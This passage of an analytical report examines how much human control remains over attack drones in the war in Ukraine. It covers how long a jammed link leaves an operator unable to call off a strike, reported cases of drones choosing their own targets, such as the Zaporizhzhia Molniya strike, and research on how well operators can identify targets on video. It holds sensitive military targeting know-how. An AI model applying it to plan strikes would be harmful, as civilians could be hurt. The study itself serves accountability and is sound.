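A longer lock distance lets the operator commit the drone before it enters the jammed area, but it also lengthens the time in which a broken link can leave the operator unable to call off the strike. The table gives the maximum for that time at each module's stated range, assuming the drone flies at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the target stays still and the link fails immediately after lock-on.

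| Lock distance | Module | Time to impact | Person walking at 1.4 m/s covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | Early Underdog | 16 seconds | 22 m |
| 500 m | TFL-1 as described in 2025 | 20 seconds | 28 m |
| 1,000 m | TFL-1 on the Kolibri, 2026 | 40 seconds | 56 m |
| 2,000 m | Underdog, summer 2025 | 80 seconds | 112 m |

With the early Underdog, a person could reach the target before the drone only if they were within about 22 metres of it at lock-on, where the operator has a fair chance of seeing them. If the drone locks on from 2,000 metres, the person could start about 110 metres away, perhaps inside a house or behind a line of trees. The operator would not see them arrive and could not stop the drone.

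The longer the link lasts, the less time the operator spends unable to veto the strike. If a drone locks on at 2,000 metres and loses contact 300 metres from the target, the operator has no veto for only the last 12 seconds. Until then, the operator can watch and call off the strike as usual. The operator could also wait before locking on, but might then lose the link before marking a target.

The gap is longer when the target is moving away. If a truck drives directly away from the drone at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the drone gains only 15 metres on it each second, so an attack from 1,000 metres takes 67 seconds instead of 40. The truck travels about 670 metres in that time, so it may be in a village when the drone hits it, even if the operator marked it on an empty road.

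Locking on from further away also gives the operator less visual detail to judge the target by. An object 2,000 metres away looks a fifth as wide as it does from 400 metres, unless the camera zooms in. If the link fails straight after lock-on, the operator never gets the closer view that might have prompted a wave-off.

### Does the operator's decision still stand?

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers generally treat the human decision as complete once the operator has marked the target. Pavlov and Hunder report Ukraine's position that a human must make any decision to strike. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says all the systems now in the field keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. American policy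 is compatible with this view because, if communications are lost, it bars a semi-autonomous weapon only from attacking targets that no operator had selected.

Older weapons offer some support for this reading. A gunner cannot call back an artillery shell, but people still regard the gunner as having chosen where to aim it. By the same logic, a drone that loses its link is an ordinary projectile, though probably a more accurate one, and the person who launched it remains responsible for judging that the attack was acceptable.

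The opposing reading is that the operator's approval is no longer valid. The operator approved an attack on a certain object in a certain scene, and 80 seconds later the scene may include people who were not there before. An operator who could still see and act might have to cancel the attack. The artillery comparison is also imperfect, because a drone can follow a truck to a place nobody checked, while a shell goes to the place the gunner chose.

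After the link fails, the operator's choice of target can remain valid as long as the tracker stays on the same object, but the judgement about who else might be hurt goes out of date much faster. An operator who expects to lose contact can allow for this by asking before lock-on whether anyone could reach the target in the next 80 seconds, and where a moving vehicle might be by then. The answer may be clear enough at an abandoned warehouse, but it usually won't be on a road into a town. An operator who relies on being able to wave off the strike later, when jamming will block the command, has not really made the decision that the attack requires.

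### Keeping the video with a cable

Fibre-optic drones don't use a radio link. Each drone carries a spool of glass fibre, which unwinds behind it and connects it to the operator. The cable carries both video and commands, and jammers cannot interrupt either, according to *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned. The picture is clear enough to help operators tell real vehicles from inflatable decoys. Unless the cable breaks, the operator can watch and steer until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill or inside a building where radio would fail.

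A former defence minister said that Ukraine was sending more than 50,000 of these drones to the front each month, according to EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*. An analyst says in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) that the longest recorded cables reach 50 km.

The spool's weight reduces the explosive a drone can carry, and a long trailing cable makes the drone harder to fly, so pilots need special training. Braszko adds that cables glinting in the sun can lead the enemy back to the crew. The cables snag less often than people expected, even in forests, but they break more easily when a drone circles an object. The live link lets the operator call off a dive at any moment, but circling back for another look could break the cable.

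The price of fibre has also risen, from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. The founder of TAF Industries, which builds the Kolibri, told the Financial Times that fibre for a drone with a 30 km range can cost nearly $1,000. Some manufacturers are turning to radio control or to Starlink terminals, which cost about $300.

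Velhan puts the price of a TFL-1, a module that lets the drone finish without its operator, at $50–100. That is about a tenth of the price of a cable that keeps the operator in control over a 30 km flight.

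## Are some drones already choosing targets without an operator?

With target lock, an operator chooses an object and may then lose control over what happens to it. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and Ukrainian investigators say nobody had chosen the object it was heading for. A Ukrainian manufacturer says his drones killed soldiers in a similar way in 2024. Most of the evidence for these attacks comes from officials of a country at war or from companies that build the weapons. The cases also differ in how much people decided before launch.

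### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces. On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation of the strike, and several outlets have summarised it. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators launched the Molniya and about five other drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had no radio link to the operators. As the Molniya approached, its software picked what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

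The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died later of their injuries. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that Ukraine's state news agency initially reported two deaths and nine injuries.

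Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The drone hit a building on the way to its target, so the software's choice of target did not directly cause the deaths. These drones had no pilot. A pilot with live video might have steered over the building, or seen the people and turned away.

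### How strong the evidence is

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). They found cameras on the drones but no antennas for contacting an operator. Air-defence officials said none of the drones in the group had transmitted radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was flying the drones or watching their video, but weaker evidence about who chose the target, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates without radio contact.

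Investigators also found Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost as little as $249. Nvidia identified the modules from photographs, so a source outside Ukraine has confirmed the hardware. But a computer that can recognise a propane tank can also follow a target that an operator has marked, or navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

The main evidence for autonomous targeting is therefore the software. The module was not encrypted, and the investigators said they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code naming the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. If they read the code correctly, the drone's designers meant it to look for targets as well as navigate. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions anyone outside Ukraine who has checked the code.

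Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two other AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. That drone's intended target, the propane tanks, is also inferred, since the drone hit a wall first.

Even if the investigators are right, it is unclear how much the software decided. Tom's Hardware reports that people sent the drone to the petrol station and the software chose the final aim point. Hindustan Times reports that operators did not designate a target but sent the drone to an area to find something in a category it had learned. If the drone could attack only that station, people had arguably selected the target and left the software to choose which part to hit, but if it could have attacked a propane tank three streets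 away, the software was selecting the target. Settling this would require knowing how far from its programmed destination the drone could search and what it would do if it found nothing.

### Russia's V2U

Russia had tried self-targeting drones before the Molniya. Tom's Hardware reports that the V2U, a loitering munition, had been in combat since February 2025 and went through months of self-targeting trials. Ukraine's military intelligence took a V2U apart in 2025 and found a Jetson Orin inside. AI-guided test flights of the Molniya followed in May 2026.

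In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described what was probably the same model, without naming it. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had seen six of the drones flying together, with wings in different colours so they could recognise one another. Each reportedly carried a 3 kg warhead up to 80 km, navigated by the terrain below, and selected targets without an operator approving the strike.

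Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six, which is a lot for a trial. The figures do not show how many drones found a target, or how often the target was the right kind of object. People still decided when to launch the drones and presumably where to send them.

### Ukraine's quadcopters and the Crimea tests

In June 2026, New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, said that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the mode (AVbrief, *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). The drones had no video feed or other link to a crew. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers died.

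By this account, people chose the area and time of the attack but did not limit it to any class of target. Their instruction would not have excluded a medic, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. They delegated more than people did in the Zaporizhzhia strike, where the drone had reportedly been trained on a list of object types.

The evidence is mostly one man's claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces it to Kokhanovskyy and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He has an interest in the subject because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a person only at the last step. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, which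 may make it less likely that he invented it.

The quadcopters sent back no video, so the count of two dead must have come from another source, such as a surveillance drone. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks of this kind may leave few operator logs or recordings, which makes it hard to disprove a manufacturer's boast or prove an unlawful killing.

The claim has some support from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, who told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his remarks, Ukrainian quadcopters also killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He may have meant Kokhanovskyy's test or a different one. Fedorov was better placed to know than a manufacturer, but he also advocates such technology. NV's *Fedorov says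 robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports his view that machines should do the fighting where they can.

Meduza had found no reports of deaths from the Crimea tests by late August. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and its rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Fedorov's account fits that position only if testing a weapon against real enemy equipment does not count as fielding it and the rules make an exception for tests.

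### What does the Hornet select?

The Hornet is harder to classify because people disagree about what it does on an ordinary mission. Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, designed the $6,000 fixed-wing drone, which has a range of more than 100 km. Ukrainian brigades use it against Russian supply trucks.

George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet can select its own target, recognising a Russian truck or armoured vehicle even without a connection to the pilot, but that the exact role of AI remains unclear. The interview appears in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not reply.

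Other evidence suggests that the Hornet has a pilot. Russians who examined a downed Hornet photographed antennas in its wings, and a Russian military blogger said that its control signal is hidden among civilian Wi-Fi traffic. The Azov Brigade credits "pilots" with its Hornet strikes. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, said that humans are involved in all fielded systems.

Published videos show a red square around a truck before the Hornet dives. The square could mark an object the pilot chose, one the software found and the pilot approved, or one the software chose while the pilot only watched. The drone was evidently transmitting video for at least part of the attack, since the explosion would normally destroy anything stored on board, but that does not prove that a person made the decision.

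Both accounts could be true if the Hornet can select a target by itself but its crews usually make the selection. A crew might also change modes during a flight, for instance when jamming cuts the link. The drone's ability to select targets would then be weak evidence of how often its operators let it do so.

### The Swedish trial

A Swedish demonstration shows more clearly how people can set limits before launch. The start-up Scaleout Systems supplied target-finding software for a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* dates the demonstration to January 2026, but many readers learned of it only in September, from articles such as *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

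The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the objects it found, flew to the top-ranked one, an armoured engineering vehicle, and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. People had set the mission's parameters, including a map called "human-drawn" in Amir's headline, and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by to take control if something went wrong.

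In Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company explains how its software chose targets in a separate arctic test:

1. A camera and a recognition model find objects, assign each a class, such as "radar vehicle", and record how confident the model is.
2. The software estimates each object's position.
3. A formula scores the objects according to priorities that people can set before the mission.
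4. The drone pursues the object with the highest score, and can switch if a higher-priority one appears.
5. If the drone loses sight of the object, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

People thus chose the priorities, while the software applied them to particular vehicles. Scaleout's description does not mention a check for civilians nearby.

A wrong label can also send the drone to the wrong place. The software estimates an object's distance by multiplying the camera's focal length in pixels by the object's real width, then dividing by its width in pixels. It takes the real width from the object's class. If it labels a car 2 metres wide as a military vehicle 3 metres wide, it will overestimate the distance by 50%. Scaleout reports that averaging many video frames brought its position estimates within 1 to 2 metres of the true location, but averaging would not remove an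 error caused by the same wrong label in every frame.

### What people still decided

People chose when to launch in every case. The table sets out what else they decided, with ordinary target lock for comparison.

| Case | Particular object | Class of object | Area | Intervention after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target lock | Operator | Operator | Operator | Possible while the link works |
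| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Software, reportedly | Developers, through training | Operators, by programming the petrol station | None |
| V2U | Software, reportedly | Probably developers, through training | Presumably operators | Strike needs no approval |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Software, reportedly | Apparently no limit | Crew | None |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Software, by Fedorov's account | Fuel storage and military equipment | Presumably the testers | Unknown |
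| Hornet | Disputed | Trucks and armoured vehicles, according to Barros | Crew | Possible while the link works |
| Swedish trial | Software | People, by setting priorities | People, reportedly on a map | Pilot in reserve |

Choosing an area gives people more control when the area is small and the drone stays there briefly. Someone who sends a drone to a fenced ammunition depot for two minutes can predict fairly well what it will find. Sending it to search 20 km of road for half an hour leaves far more to the software, because vehicles that nobody has seen will pass through.

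### Why armies remove the choice

Jamming is the most direct reason to let a drone choose targets without an operator. If jamming cuts the link before the operator has marked an object, the drone has to abandon the attack, fly to a stored location or choose a target itself.

Range creates a similar problem. France 24 found that nine of 13 published Hornet strikes took place more than 80 km from the front. A Russian blogger put the drone's usual altitude at about 200 metres. At that height, a direct radio link to an antenna 2 metres off the ground can reach about 64 km over flat land. Crews can extend that range with relays or satellites, but each adds another link that can fail.

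Software can also make up for a shortage of skilled, attentive operators. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* argues that automatic recognition reduces the effects of fatigue, stress and uneven training. A crew that flies each drone by video can attack with only as many drones at once as it has pilots. Software can remove that limit and let the crew send drones in waves of six, as Russia did at Zaporizhzhia.

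The faster a drone flies, the less time its operator has to decide. CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres. At 200 km/h, the Hornet's reported attack speed, a drone covers 1 km in 18 seconds and 300 metres in about five. Scaleout's software takes about 30 milliseconds to process a video frame.

These are stronger arguments for automating flight than for automating the choice of target. An army can get the higher hit rates that CSIS attributes to autonomous navigation while a person still picks the target. Letting the drone choose helps most when the link fails before anyone has found a target, or when there are more drones than people to direct them.

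### How common are such drones?

The Institute for the Study of War assessed in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It expected ordinary FPV drones to remain dominant over the following months because they were cheaper and easier to adapt. One Ukrainian developer complained that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

The technology has improved since then. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, Hindustan Times reports. The ministry also said successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That figure covers AI guidance in general, so it is not a count of drones choosing their own targets. The ministry said a person still decides whether to use the technology.

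Operators still normally seem to choose the target. Meduza reported in August 2026 that armies had used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using a drone with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 terminal-guidance module. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR that this kind of image recognition could also let a drone choose a target. An army might therefore remove the operator's choice through a software update, without visibly changing the drone.

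The software still works less well in unfamiliar conditions. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, said in an interview that a model trained in the desert would work poorly in a city, and the company acknowledges that heavy fog caused problems for its models in the arctic test. Camouflage and new types of target can also reduce accuracy. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put up about 390 km of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks so that software will not recognise the tanks.

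## How well can an operator identify a target on live video?

With most attack drones, an operator still chooses the target from what is visible on a small screen. An operator who sees a shape on a road has to work out four things.

| Judgement | The operator's question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there something here that matters? | Yes, on the road beside the trees |
| Recognition | What type of object is it? | A tank, not a truck |
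| Identification | Exactly which model is it? | A T-72, not a T-90 |
| Lawfulness | May I attack it, here and now? | It depends on whose it is, what it is doing and who is nearby |

A better camera helps an operator detect, recognize and identify a target, but it cannot show whether an attack would be lawful. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so an operator who names the model correctly may still not know whose tank it is. A sharp picture of a pickup truck may not show whether the men in the back are soldiers or builders. Imaging researchers use "identify" to mean naming the model, while soldiers usually also mean determining which side the object belongs to.

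Armed forces rely on live aerial video when they judge whether an attack would be legal, according to *Above the law* (2023), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross. One of its examples is an Israeli strike that killed four children and injured four others. Israeli military investigators concluded that the people who identified the target had misinterpreted the drone's images.

### How much detail an observer needs

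The classic rule comes from John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army and published his results in 1958. He measured detail in line pairs. If a target were painted with alternating dark and light stripes, the number of line pairs the camera resolves would be the most dark-and-light pairs that could fit across the target while someone watching through the camera could still tell the stripes apart.

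*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the number of line pairs that gave a group of observers a 50% chance of success at each task. The observers needed about 1 line pair to detect an object, 1.4 to tell which way it was facing, 4 to recognise its type and 6.4 to identify it. These are averages with wide margins, such as plus or minus 1.5 for identification.

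A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each line pair, one for the dark stripe and one for the light. Suppose a drone's camera produces a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers an angle of 10 degrees. These are assumed values, not the Switchblade's specifications. At 2 km, the picture covers about 350 metres from side to side (2 × 2,000 × tan 5°), so each pixel covers 0.27 metres. A vehicle 2.3 metres across spans about 8 pixels, or 4 line pairs, which gives the operator an even chance of recognising it but a lower chance of identifying it. At 1.3 km, the vehicle spans about 13 pixels, and the chance of identifying it rises to about half.

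A formula that grew out of Johnson's later work gives the chance of success at other levels of detail:

P = r^E ÷ (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

Here r is the number of line pairs across the target divided by the number needed for a 50% chance. The table applies the formula to the 2.3-metre vehicle and adds the time to impact at the Switchblade 600's sprint speed of 185 km/h.

| Distance | Ground across the picture | Pixels across the vehicle | Chance of recognising it | Chance of identifying it | Time to impact |
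|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 350 m | 8 | 54% | 21% | 39 seconds |
| 1,300 m | 227 m | 13 | 86% | 51% | 25 seconds |
| 1,000 m | 175 m | 17 | 96% | 73% | 19 seconds |
| 750 m | 131 m | 22 | 99% | 90% | 15 seconds |
| 500 m | 87 m | 34 | Over 99% | 99% | 10 seconds |

An operator who starts a dive from 2 km without zooming in has roughly an even chance of telling a tank from a truck. The picture becomes good enough to identify the vehicle with 90% reliability only 15 seconds before impact. If a wave-off takes five seconds, the operator has only about ten seconds to use that better view to decide whether to call off the strike.

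The 90% figure is less certain than the 50% one because researchers have published several versions of the exponent E, as Leachtenauer notes in a 2003 conference paper. Going from a 50% to a 90% chance takes 1.75 times as many line pairs with the version above, but 3.56 times as many with another. Under that other version, the operator in this example would have to wait until the drone was about 370 metres from the vehicle, or seven seconds from impact.

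People are much harder to see than vehicles. Someone half a metre wide spans fewer than two pixels at 2 km, or just under one line pair, which gives slightly worse than even odds of detection. An operator could therefore recognise a truck and miss the person standing next to it. These odds are only a rough guide, because they come from Johnson's figures for military objects.

### What makes the picture worse

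Johnson knew his numbers would change with the viewing angle and the picture's contrast. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, he offered them as a rough guide, and nobody initially expected engineers to use them outside his branch of the Army.

The US Army's 1990 ACQUIRE model partly addressed the angle problem by counting line pairs across an average of the target's height and width. It also lowered the number of line pairs needed for identification from 6.4 to 6. By this measure, if the vehicle in the example is 2.3 metres high and 6 metres long, an operator 2 km away has about a 61% chance of identifying it from the side and a 24% chance from the front.

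Background objects also make targets harder to detect. A 1983 study found that observers needed 0.5 line pairs for a 50% chance of detecting a target in a plain scene, but 2.5 in a cluttered one. The traditional estimate is that observers need only about two-thirds as much detail for a moving target as for a stationary one. A truck parked in a village is therefore harder to detect than one driving across a field, and civilians are more likely to be nearby.

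Thermal cameras lose details such as paint colours and markings. In a 2003 comparison, observers needed 7.5 line pairs with an ordinary camera and 11.5 with a thermal one. At the same resolution, the operator of a thermal camera would have to be about a third closer to identify a target equally well.

The heat contrast between a person and the background can also disappear. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) reports test flights in which both human viewers and software missed people who were hidden by vegetation, about as warm as the ground, or close to hot rocks. Someone lying on hot soil on a summer afternoon may barely show up on a thermal camera, even if they would be easy to see at midnight.

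Fog and smoke reduce contrast for both kinds of camera, though fog usually affects ordinary cameras more. In a simplified calculation that Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce, the chance of detection at the longest range falls from 85% in perfectly clear air to 32% when a tenth of the light gets through.

The video loses more detail because the drone has to compress it to fit the radio link. Researchers model this loss partly as blur, which can reduce image quality more than grain does. When Air Force photo interpreters rated 250 military scenes in 1981, adding blur to a grainy picture lowered their ratings much more than adding grain to a blurred one. Software may not be able to repair the damage. When researchers boosted the contrast of images in 2008, observers did not recognise significantly more targets, possibly because the features they needed were still too blurred to see.

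Camera shake is a problem because each pixel covers such a small angle. In the worked example, one pixel covers 0.008 degrees, so a wobble of a tenth of a degree moves the picture by 13 pixels, more than the width of the vehicle at 2 km. A wobble during a single frame blurs the vehicle into the background, while a wobble between frames makes it jump about on the screen. Stabilised mounts and software reduce both effects, but they are less effective in wind and sharp turns.

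### The models that replaced Johnson's

Johnson's method measures only the finest stripes a viewer can make out, so two cameras can score the same even if one gives a crisp picture and the other a hazy one. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called Johnson's criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason and introduced the targeting task performance (TTP) metric.

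TTP accounts for broad stripes as well as fine ones. For each stripe width, it divides the target's contrast by the lowest contrast a viewer could see through that camera, then takes the square root. It adds up the results and scales the total by the target's size and distance. A hazy picture scores lower because its broad shapes are faint too. The method also corrects for lucky guesses, since random answers to a yes-or-no question will be right half the time.

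TTP is more accurate but harder to use, because researchers must run experiments to find the score that gives a 50% chance of success for each combination of camera, scene and type of target. As a shortcut, some multiply Johnson's numbers by 2.7. In another method, triangle orientation discrimination, observers look at a small triangle instead of stripes and report which way it points.

These models describe the average of a group, and individuals can be far from it. In a 1969 test of reading letters and symbols, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. Sjaardema and colleagues found no model that fully accounts for these differences. An army can therefore use a model to choose a camera, but it has to test a particular operator to find out whether he or she can tell a tank from a tractor.

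### Zooming in

An operator can zoom in to get more detail without flying the drone closer, but the picture then covers less ground. If the operator in the worked example narrows the field of view from 10 degrees to 2.5 degrees at 2 km, the vehicle spans 34 pixels instead of 8, and the chance of identifying it rises from 21% to 99%.

However, the width of ground in view shrinks from 350 metres to 87. With the vehicle in the centre, the operator can see only about 44 metres to either side, less than the 54 metres a person can walk during the dive. *Active Visual Perception* describes the same trade-off for search drones, which get a better look by flying lower but are then exposed to more obstacles.

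While the drone circles, the operator can switch between the two views, looking closely at the vehicle and then checking the surroundings. Once the dive begins, there is little time for this. A second drone watching from a distance, or a wide-angle camera alongside the zoomed one, would help if someone is free to look at the extra picture.

A camera with more pixels could also show more detail without narrowing the view. Doubling the number of pixels in both directions would give the vehicle 16 pixels at 2 km, and the view would still cover 350 metres. But the drone would have four times as many pixels to send, and if the radio link could not carry them, heavier compression would blur some of the added detail.

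### What half a second of delay does

Live video is always slightly delayed, because the drone has to record, compress and transmit each frame before the operator's tablet can display it. If this takes half a second, a drone flying towards the target at 185 km/h (51 metres per second) is about 26 metres closer than it was when it recorded the frame.

At a distance of 500 metres, those 26 metres hardly change how the target looks, so a short delay does little to hinder identification. The delay matters more when the scene changes. If a child runs out from behind a wall three seconds before impact, the operator first sees the child with two and a half seconds left. Video of the last half-second of flight reaches the screen after the explosion, if at all.

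Delay can also cause an operator to mark the wrong thing. A car driving at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in half a second, which is more than its own length. If it is crossing the picture, the operator taps the place where the car used to be. Software can correct for this by finding the object in the frame the operator saw and tracking it forward to the newest frame. If the software applies the tap directly to the newest frame instead, it may lock on to the road or the car behind.

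### Finding people in drone images

Experiments with people are a useful check on the formulas, which give the odds of success under idealized conditions. In *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions*, Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) tested ten people on thermal images from mountain-rescue operations and exercises. Five belonged to search-and-rescue teams and knew how to use thermal cameras on drones, while the other five had never searched such images.

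Each participant looked through about 200 pictures, with ten seconds for each, and drew a box wherever they suspected a person. Many of the people were only about 10 pixels high. The researchers counted a box as correct if it overlapped a person's true position by more than 10%. They measured how many of the people each participant found and how many of the boxes were correct.

All ten participants did better than the researchers' best detection software, although it took only about 3 milliseconds per image. The experienced searchers barely outperformed the beginners. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because each group had only five people and every participant saw a different batch of pictures. The result does suggest that someone with no training can often find a small warm figure in a still image within ten seconds.

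A drone operator's job in combat is harder than the rescue task because the picture moves, soldiers try to hide and someone may be shooting at the crew. The rescue task also only required detection, so nobody had to say whether a figure was a soldier, a medic or a shepherd, and a wrong box had no consequences.

### Telling who someone is

Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2017), in *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone*, tested what people can tell about someone from drone footage. They filmed a university football match with a small drone flying no higher than 15 metres. High-definition cameras and the plain green pitch behind the players made the conditions fairly easy.

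In the first experiment, 40 students compared three drone images with a good photograph of a face and decided, with no time limit, whether they showed the same person. When they did, the students recognized the match only 48% of the time with the drone's built-in camera and 37% with a GoPro attached to the drone. When the images showed two different people, the students wrongly called them a match 27% of the time with the built-in camera and 33% with the GoPro.

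Even people who knew the players correctly identified fewer than half of them. Ten members of the football group, who had not played that day, saw the drone images without the photographs. They correctly named 36% of the players they knew by sight and mistook 27% for somebody else. They also mistook 19% of the players they did not know for someone they knew. Seventeen colleagues of the players did worse, naming 8% correctly and mistaking 16% for somebody else.

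The researchers then showed ten-second video clips to 16 members of the group, some of whom had played in the match. Video did not increase the share of correct answers, which was 33%, but the viewers mistook only 9% of familiar players for someone else. They more often gave no answer, which is the safer error before an attack. They still named 31% of the players they did not know. Of the seven viewers who appeared in the footage, only three recognised themselves.

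Operators of small attack drones seldom need to identify a particular person by face, so the last experiment may be more relevant to them. Sixty volunteers judged the players' sex, race and age, half of them from drone images and half from good photographs.

| Judgement | Correct from drone images | Correct from good photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 63% | 99% |
| Race | 42% | 74% |
| Age, within a ten-year band | 27% | 46% |

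All the players were men, so the 63% does not measure how often viewers would recognise a woman. Viewers could also answer "cannot tell", so not every failure was a wrong guess. Even so, an operator who assumes that everyone in a group is a man of fighting age may be assuming more than the picture shows.

The participants were mostly students and university staff, not trained analysts, and they could not zoom in or have the drone circle. A military camera with a strong zoom should do better than the small drone used at the football match. But Bindemann and colleagues point out that some police and military drones have lower-resolution cameras than theirs and fly higher than 15 metres.

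### Recognising vehicles and weapons

Training seems to help more when the operator has to learn what to look for. O'Kane and O'Connor tested training software on 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas. The software taught the shapes and positions of the hot spots that engines and exhausts produce in thermal images of military vehicles. The soldiers became significantly better at recognising the vehicles. In the rescue images, by contrast, participants only had to find a person, which most adults already know how to do.

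Other research also suggests that observers rely on particular features to identify targets. They tend to confuse aircraft that have the same engine intakes, and they find tanks harder to identify without fuel drums and other distinctive equipment. A 1996 study found that the ability to spot critical features explained differences in performance better than distance or target size. Training operators on the vehicles they will encounter, including local tractors and buses, may therefore help as much as a somewhat better camera.

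There is much less evidence about identifying weapons. Army researchers have been developing criteria for judging what a person is carrying or doing, such as pointing a rifle or using an axe. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, a 2025 review, included only four studies that compared trained observers with ordinary people at spotting threats in video. One tested whether eight CCTV operators and eight members of the public could detect a concealed firearm in staged CCTV footage. A street camera gives a closer and steadier view than a drone, so even good results on CCTV would be weak evidence that a drone operator could spot a rifle from 1 km away.

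### Time pressure and fatigue

An operator with a lot of ground to search can miss a target even if it is large enough to recognise. In 1978, US Army researchers estimated the average time to find a target in a single picture as 6.8 seconds divided by r, the same ratio as in the formula above. The search time increases in proportion to the number of pictures.

Suppose the vehicle from the worked example is in a cluttered area that takes ten pictures to cover from 2 km. If observers need 2.5 line pairs for an even chance of detecting it, the average search takes about 40 seconds. An operator has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding the vehicle within 20 seconds and a two-in-three chance within a minute, but about 12% of observers would never find it. An original Switchblade 600 has eight minutes left after a 60 km flight, which is enough time for several such searches.

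People also search unevenly. A 1969 review summarised by Sjaardema and colleagues describes observers who repeatedly checked likely spots, forgot other parts of the scene and found targets near the centre faster than those at the edges. An operator watching a truck in the middle of the screen may be slow to notice someone walking in from the side, even when the person is in plain view.

Fatigue probably makes operators less accurate, though there is little direct evidence for drone video. According to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025), soldiers still monitor drone feeds by eye, searching large areas of terrain. Büttner and colleagues cite research showing that motivation and alertness decline during long mental tasks, but did not measure how their own participants' accuracy changed over time. They knew of no earlier study of fatigue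 in people searching images for such small objects.

The effect of pressure is less obvious. According to the 1969 review, observers under pressure found targets faster than those who were not. But finding more targets can mean seeing some that aren't there. In experiments in 1995, military observers tended to respond as soon as they noticed something, whereas civilians tended to wait until they were certain. Responding quickly makes sense for a soldier who may be killed by a tank they failed to report, but it makes a wrongful strike more likely when that soldier is about to attack what might be a farm vehicle.

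## Does watching the target prevent wrongful strikes?

Live video protects a civilian only if somebody notices the civilian, understands what they are doing and tells whoever decides on the attack. The decision-maker must then be willing to hold fire. One operator may do all of this, or several people may share the work. The table distinguishes the errors that can occur in this process.

| Error | Example | What might prevent it |
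|---|---|---|
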